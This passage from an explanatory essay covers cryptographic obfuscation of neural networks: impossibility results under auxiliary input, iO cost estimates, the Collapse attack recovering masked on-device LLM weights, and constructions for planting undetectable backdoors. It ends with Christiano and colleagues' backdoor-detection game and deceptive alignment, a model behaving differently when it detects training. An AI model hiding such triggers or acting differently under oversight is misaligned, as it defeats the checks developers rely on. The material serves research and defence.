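Independent information can make a difference even though an attacker's program could contain it from the beginning, because the ordinary definition allows a different simulator for each attacker. If the attacker's program contains a large number that nobody can factor, its simulator may contain the factors. Bitansky and colleagues point out that such a simulator may exist even though nobody could find it, so an attack might succeed in practice without contradicting the security proof. They prove that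 security with auxiliary input is equivalent to having a universal simulator, which receives the attacker's code and works for all attackers. For randomly drawn programs, independent auxiliary input is enough for this equivalence.

### Programs whose answers look too random to compress

The stronger definition rules out obfuscation for many ordinary cryptographic programs. The property responsible is pseudo-entropy, which measures how random a program's answers appear.

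A pseudorandom function with a 128-bit key has a lot of pseudoentropy, because even a billion of its outputs look like coin tosses to anyone without the key.

Bitansky and colleagues say that a family of programs has pseudo-entropy at least p if there is a polynomial-size set of inputs on which a program's answers can be replaced with a random list without any efficient black-box user noticing. The list must be drawn so that no particular list has a probability above 2^−p. The family has super-polynomial pseudo-entropy if such a set exists for every polynomial p. Pseudorandom functions have this property. Goldwasser and Kalai show that secure encryption programs and randomized signature programs also have it if they take their random choices from a secret pseudorandom function.

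An obfuscated program is a short description of answers that seem to have no short description. Suppose the program is m bits long and its answers on I look like m + 128 coin tosses. There are fewer than 2^(m+1) programs of at most m bits, so the chance that any of them reproduces a truly random list of that length is below 2^−127. A user who can only make queries therefore cannot find a program of at most m bits that gives the right answers on I, because finding one would distinguish the real answers from a random list. Anyone with the obfuscated program already has one.

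To violate the security definition, an attacker has to turn this advantage into a bit that a simulator can't compute. Bitansky and colleagues do this with witness encryption, which locks a message with a puzzle. Anyone with a solution can open the message, and if no solution exists, it stays hidden. Here a solution is any program of at most m bits that gives the right answers on I. The attacker receives a locked bit as auxiliary input and opens it with the obfuscated program, but a simulator has no program that short that gives the right answers, so it can only guess the bit.

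The locked bit depends on the program's answers, so it is dependent auxiliary input. For the independent case, Bitansky and colleagues use an obfuscated helper program that anyone could prepare in advance. It takes any program of limited size, runs it on the inputs in I, and applies a pseudorandom function with its own hidden key to the list of answers. The attacker submits the obfuscated program and reads the result. A user with black-box access can write down the list, but she has no program within the size limit that produces those answers.

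Goldwasser and Kalai had proved less about pseudo-entropic families in general. They showed that, with dependent auxiliary input, either no family with super-polynomial pseudo-entropy can be obfuscated, or certain programs that release a secret bit to anyone who solves a public puzzle cannot be, or both. Their only unconditional result for independent auxiliary input concerned filter functions, which answer a query only if the user also supplies a solution to a puzzle. Bitansky and colleagues showed that no family with super-polynomial pseudo-entropy can be obfuscated with either kind of input, assuming witness encryption for dependent input and iO for independent input.

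These theorems rule out a guarantee that holds regardless of what attackers know, but they don't describe a practical way to steal a key. In the independent case, the attacker learns only a value that the helper program computes. In the dependent case, the locked bit can be any fact about the program that queries don't reveal, but someone who already knows that fact has to lock it and give it to the attacker. A developer might still get adequate protection in an application where no such information exists.

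Some programs with little pseudo-entropy can meet the stronger definition. Point functions have little pseudo-entropy because a random one almost certainly returns only zeros on any fixed polynomial-size set of inputs. Goldwasser and Kalai prove that every obfuscator for point functions remains secure when the adversary has independent auxiliary input.

### Whether trained networks have this property

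Neither memorised data nor leftover starting weights can give a network super-polynomial pseudo-entropy. All the random bits a network memorises fit in its file, and any obfuscated copy must contain them too. The attack needs answers that seem to contain more random bits than the copy has bits in total. A pseudorandom function with a secret key could supply such answers, but there is little reason to expect a network to learn one from natural training data.

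The last digits of a network's scores might have the same effect without any cipher. They depend on a huge number of weights and on how the computer rounds each intermediate result, so users who can't copy the network exactly may be unable to predict them. But the digits would also have to look random to every efficient observer, and whether they do is an open question. Goldwasser and Kalai note that answers can be hard to compute but easy to check, as valid signatures are, and a user would immediately notice if such answers were replaced. A developer could remove much of this possible source of pseudo-entropy by returning only labels or rounded scores.

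If a class of trained networks turned out to have too little pseudo-entropy, these two theorems would not apply to it, but the developer would still need a way to obfuscate the networks.

### Why indistinguishability obfuscation is the best possible method

If a VBB obfuscator for trained networks exists, a developer can get the same security without finding it by padding the network with enough useless gates and then applying iO. Bitansky and colleagues call iO "best possible" in this sense and credit the result to a 2007 paper by Goldwasser and Rothblum.

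Let C be the network, written as a circuit, and let O be a VBB obfuscator for its class. If C has 1 million gates and O(C) has 5 million, the developer adds 4 million useless gates to C and gets a padded circuit C′. She then publishes iO(C′). This is secure for the following reasons:

- C′ and O(C) have the same size and compute the same function, so no efficient attacker can distinguish iO(C′) from iO(O(C)).
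- Anyone who has O(C) can apply iO to it, so iO(O(C)) reveals nothing that O(C) doesn't.
- O(C) reveals nothing that black-box access doesn't, because O is a VBB obfuscator.

In symbols, for any attacker A with a one-bit output, there is a simulator S such that

Pr[A(iO(C′)) = 1] ≈ Pr[A(iO(O(C))) = 1] ≈ Pr[S^C = 1].

The developer never runs O. She needs only an upper bound on the size of its output, so the argument works even if O is too slow to run in practice. This removes one difficulty with secret exceptions. If g is exactly learnable and the exceptions are random and unrelated to it, the three-step method proves that a suitable obfuscator exists. She can then apply iO to the padded original network without learning g or finding the exceptions.

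The argument requires O(C) to agree with C on every input. If the only VBB obfuscator for trained networks made occasional errors, iO would not be guaranteed to match it. The argument also doesn't establish that any VBB obfuscator exists. A developer can apply iO to a member of the 2001 family, but an attacker will still recover the complete source code from the result.

### Applying it to a network, and the cost

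*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) describes how to apply iO to a trained neural network by converting the network into a Boolean circuit, obfuscating the circuit and converting the result back into a network. All three steps take polynomial time if an efficient iO scheme exists.

The conversions introduce small errors when the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, because the circuit reads only the first k binary digits of each. The size of the errors depends on how sensitive the network is. If changing every input by at most δ never changes the output by more than Lδ, the bounds that Kalavasis and colleagues prove add up to a total error of at most 7L/2^k. With L = 1,000 and k = 30, this is less than 0.00001. Language models don't need to approximate their inputs, since tokens are already discrete.

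Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical". Couteau likewise writes that no iO scheme he knows of would be efficient in practice.

*SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) estimates that obfuscating a program that computes the AND of 32 bits takes 23.5 minutes and produces an 11.6-gigabyte program that takes 77 seconds to evaluate each input. It credits these figures to *Implementing token-based obfuscation under (ring) LWE* (Chen, Genise and three co-authors, 2018). Token-based obfuscation is related to iO, but the user needs a fresh token from the program's owner for each input, so the figures don't measure the time or storage that iO would require.

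They still give a rough idea of how far obfuscation is from handling a neural network. Computing the AND of 32 bits takes 31 gates, so the obfuscated program takes up about 370 megabytes per gate. A digit classifier with 100,000 parameters would need roughly 100 million gates. Even if the size grew only in proportion to the number of gates, the obfuscated classifier would take up about 37 petabytes.

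### Masking weights on a user's device

Companies that want to protect models on customers' phones and computers use methods that need much less computation but lack a general security proof. Many of these methods rely on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that even the device's owner can't inspect. This environment is too slow to run a whole language model, so it disguises the weight matrices and then leaves the large matrix multiplications to the ordinary graphics processor.

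Suppose a layer multiplies its input X by a weight matrix W. The protected part gives the graphics processor a masked matrix W̃, receives the product XW̃ and calculates XW from it. Adding a completely random matrix R to W would hide the weights well. But the protected part would have to compute XR to correct the result, which takes as much work as computing XW. Practical schemes therefore use masks that take little computation to undo.

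In September 2026, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that the weight masks in several published schemes are combinations of four operations:

- changing the order of the columns;
- multiplying each column by a number;
- adding a matrix that is zero almost everywhere;
- adding a low-rank matrix, which is the product of two thin matrices.

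All four preserve much of the information about the directions of the columns. If a column contains the weights 3 and 4, and the mask doubles it, the new weights are 6 and 8, which have the same ratio. Changing the order moves the column but keeps its direction. A mostly empty matrix alters only a few entries. A low-rank matrix changes the columns only within a small set of directions and leaves the rest exposed.

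This matters because companies often start from a public model and train it further on private data. If the public model has a column with weights 3.1 and 3.9, an attacker can guess that it corresponds to the masked column with 6 and 8. Zhou and colleagues' attack, Collapse, uses such matches to align several differently masked copies of the same weights. It then estimates the low-rank mask and locates the entries that the sparse mask changed. Finally, the attacker trains the resulting model on a set of the protected model's answers, typically less than 1 percent the size of the original training set. In tests on four models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the attack produced close substitutes for models protected by earlier schemes.

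The public model is a practical example of dependent auxiliary input. A mask that looks secure by itself can fail when the attacker can compare the masked model with a related one.

Zhou and colleagues also propose two operations that mix columns with one another and disturb the rows. With these, the substitutes were on average no more accurate than ones an attacker could train from the model's answers alone. But they tested the new masks only against their existing attack, without adapting it, and they don't claim the masks are secure in general.

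Jain and colleagues instead keep part of the model on a trusted server. The server adds random numbers to the values it sends to the user's device and later cancels their effect. Jain and colleagues prove that the exchange reveals nothing to the device beyond its own part of the model and the final answers. The guarantee requires no unproved cryptographic assumption, but the server has to take part in every answer. The proof also assumes that the developer has split the model so that the device's part is of little use to an attacker.

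### Finding backdoors when the code is unreadable

A perfect obfuscator would also help dishonest developers hide backdoors. Kalavasis and colleagues show that a developer can insert a backdoor into the circuit before applying iO. If iO is secure and pseudorandom generators exist, no efficient test of the published weights can distinguish the result from an honest obfuscated network.

The defender has an easier task in the backdoor game that Christiano and colleagues studied at the Alignment Research Center, because she only has to recognise the trigger when someone uses it. The altered function may differ from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs, and the trigger is drawn at random. Without a random trigger, the original and altered functions could swap roles, and the defender could not tell them apart.

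If the defender has unlimited time, the outcome depends on how varied the class is. Christiano and colleagues measure this with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d, the largest number of inputs on which functions from the class can produce every possible pattern of zeros and ones. The defender can almost always win if ε is much smaller than 1/d, but not otherwise. She predicts the answer on the suspicious input from about 1/(5ε) examples, and the chance that none of them has an altered answer is at least about 80 percent. She then repeats this with new examples and takes the majority prediction.

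This method is fast when there is an efficient learning algorithm, but if iO and one-way functions exist, the class of all polynomial-size circuits has no efficient defence. The proof uses a pseudorandom function whose key can be punctured. A punctured key computes the function at every input except one, and the function's output at that input still looks random to anyone who has only the punctured key.

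The attacker starts with an obfuscated program that contains the full key. To insert the backdoor, she punctures the key at the trigger, stores the wrong answer for that input and obfuscates the new program. The defender can't detect the backdoor. To see why, consider an intermediate version with the punctured key and the correct answer. It computes the same function as the original, so iO makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from the backdoored version in a single stored bit, and the defender can't tell which value of that bit is correct.

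Decision trees are easier to defend because you can tell from their structure where a rare change could be. A leaf at depth t, reached after t yes-or-no tests, receives a fraction 2^−t of uniformly random inputs. If the trigger reaches a leaf at depth t₁ in the original tree and one at depth t₂ in the altered tree, then at least a fraction 2^−(t₁+t₂) of all inputs reach both leaves and get different answers. So if the trees differ on at most a fraction ε = 2^−40 of inputs, t₁ + t₂ must be at least 40.

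A defender can therefore flag every input that reaches a depth of 20 or more. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about 0.1 percent of random inputs reach that depth, so false alarms are rare. The defender misses the trigger only if its leaf was deeper than 20 in the original tree, which happens with a probability of at most 0.05 percent. Flagging inputs this way is much faster than learning the tree, which would take many examples.

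Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it uses the way a program computes its answer, as this one does. They don't know of a natural class that has an efficient defence but no efficient learning algorithm, though they suggest circuits of logarithmic depth as a candidate. An example by Thomas Read shows that looking only for unusual activity inside a program may not be enough. In his example, a logical formula and an altered version of it disagree on only one of 2^n inputs. Yet on random inputs, every gate in the altered version receives each possible combination of values at least one time in eight, so no gate looks as though it exists only for the trigger.

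Nobody knows whether trained networks are more like decision trees or general circuits in this respect. Christiano and colleagues are interested in the question because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate when it detects signs of training and to behave differently otherwise. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their iO construction. They consider it much more plausible that a trained model is obfuscated in the informal sense that people find its workings hard to understand.

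They are also wary of defences that rely on learning, because a similar learning process would have produced the deceptive behaviour. A mechanistic defence might do better if it could recognise the part of the network that detects whether the model is in training. Unlike the defender in the game, developers can also examine the training data and the whole training process. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this might be enough to find a trigger in a network whose weights are unreadable. In their own construction, a defender with the original key could compute the correct answer on any input and would immediately recognise the trigger.
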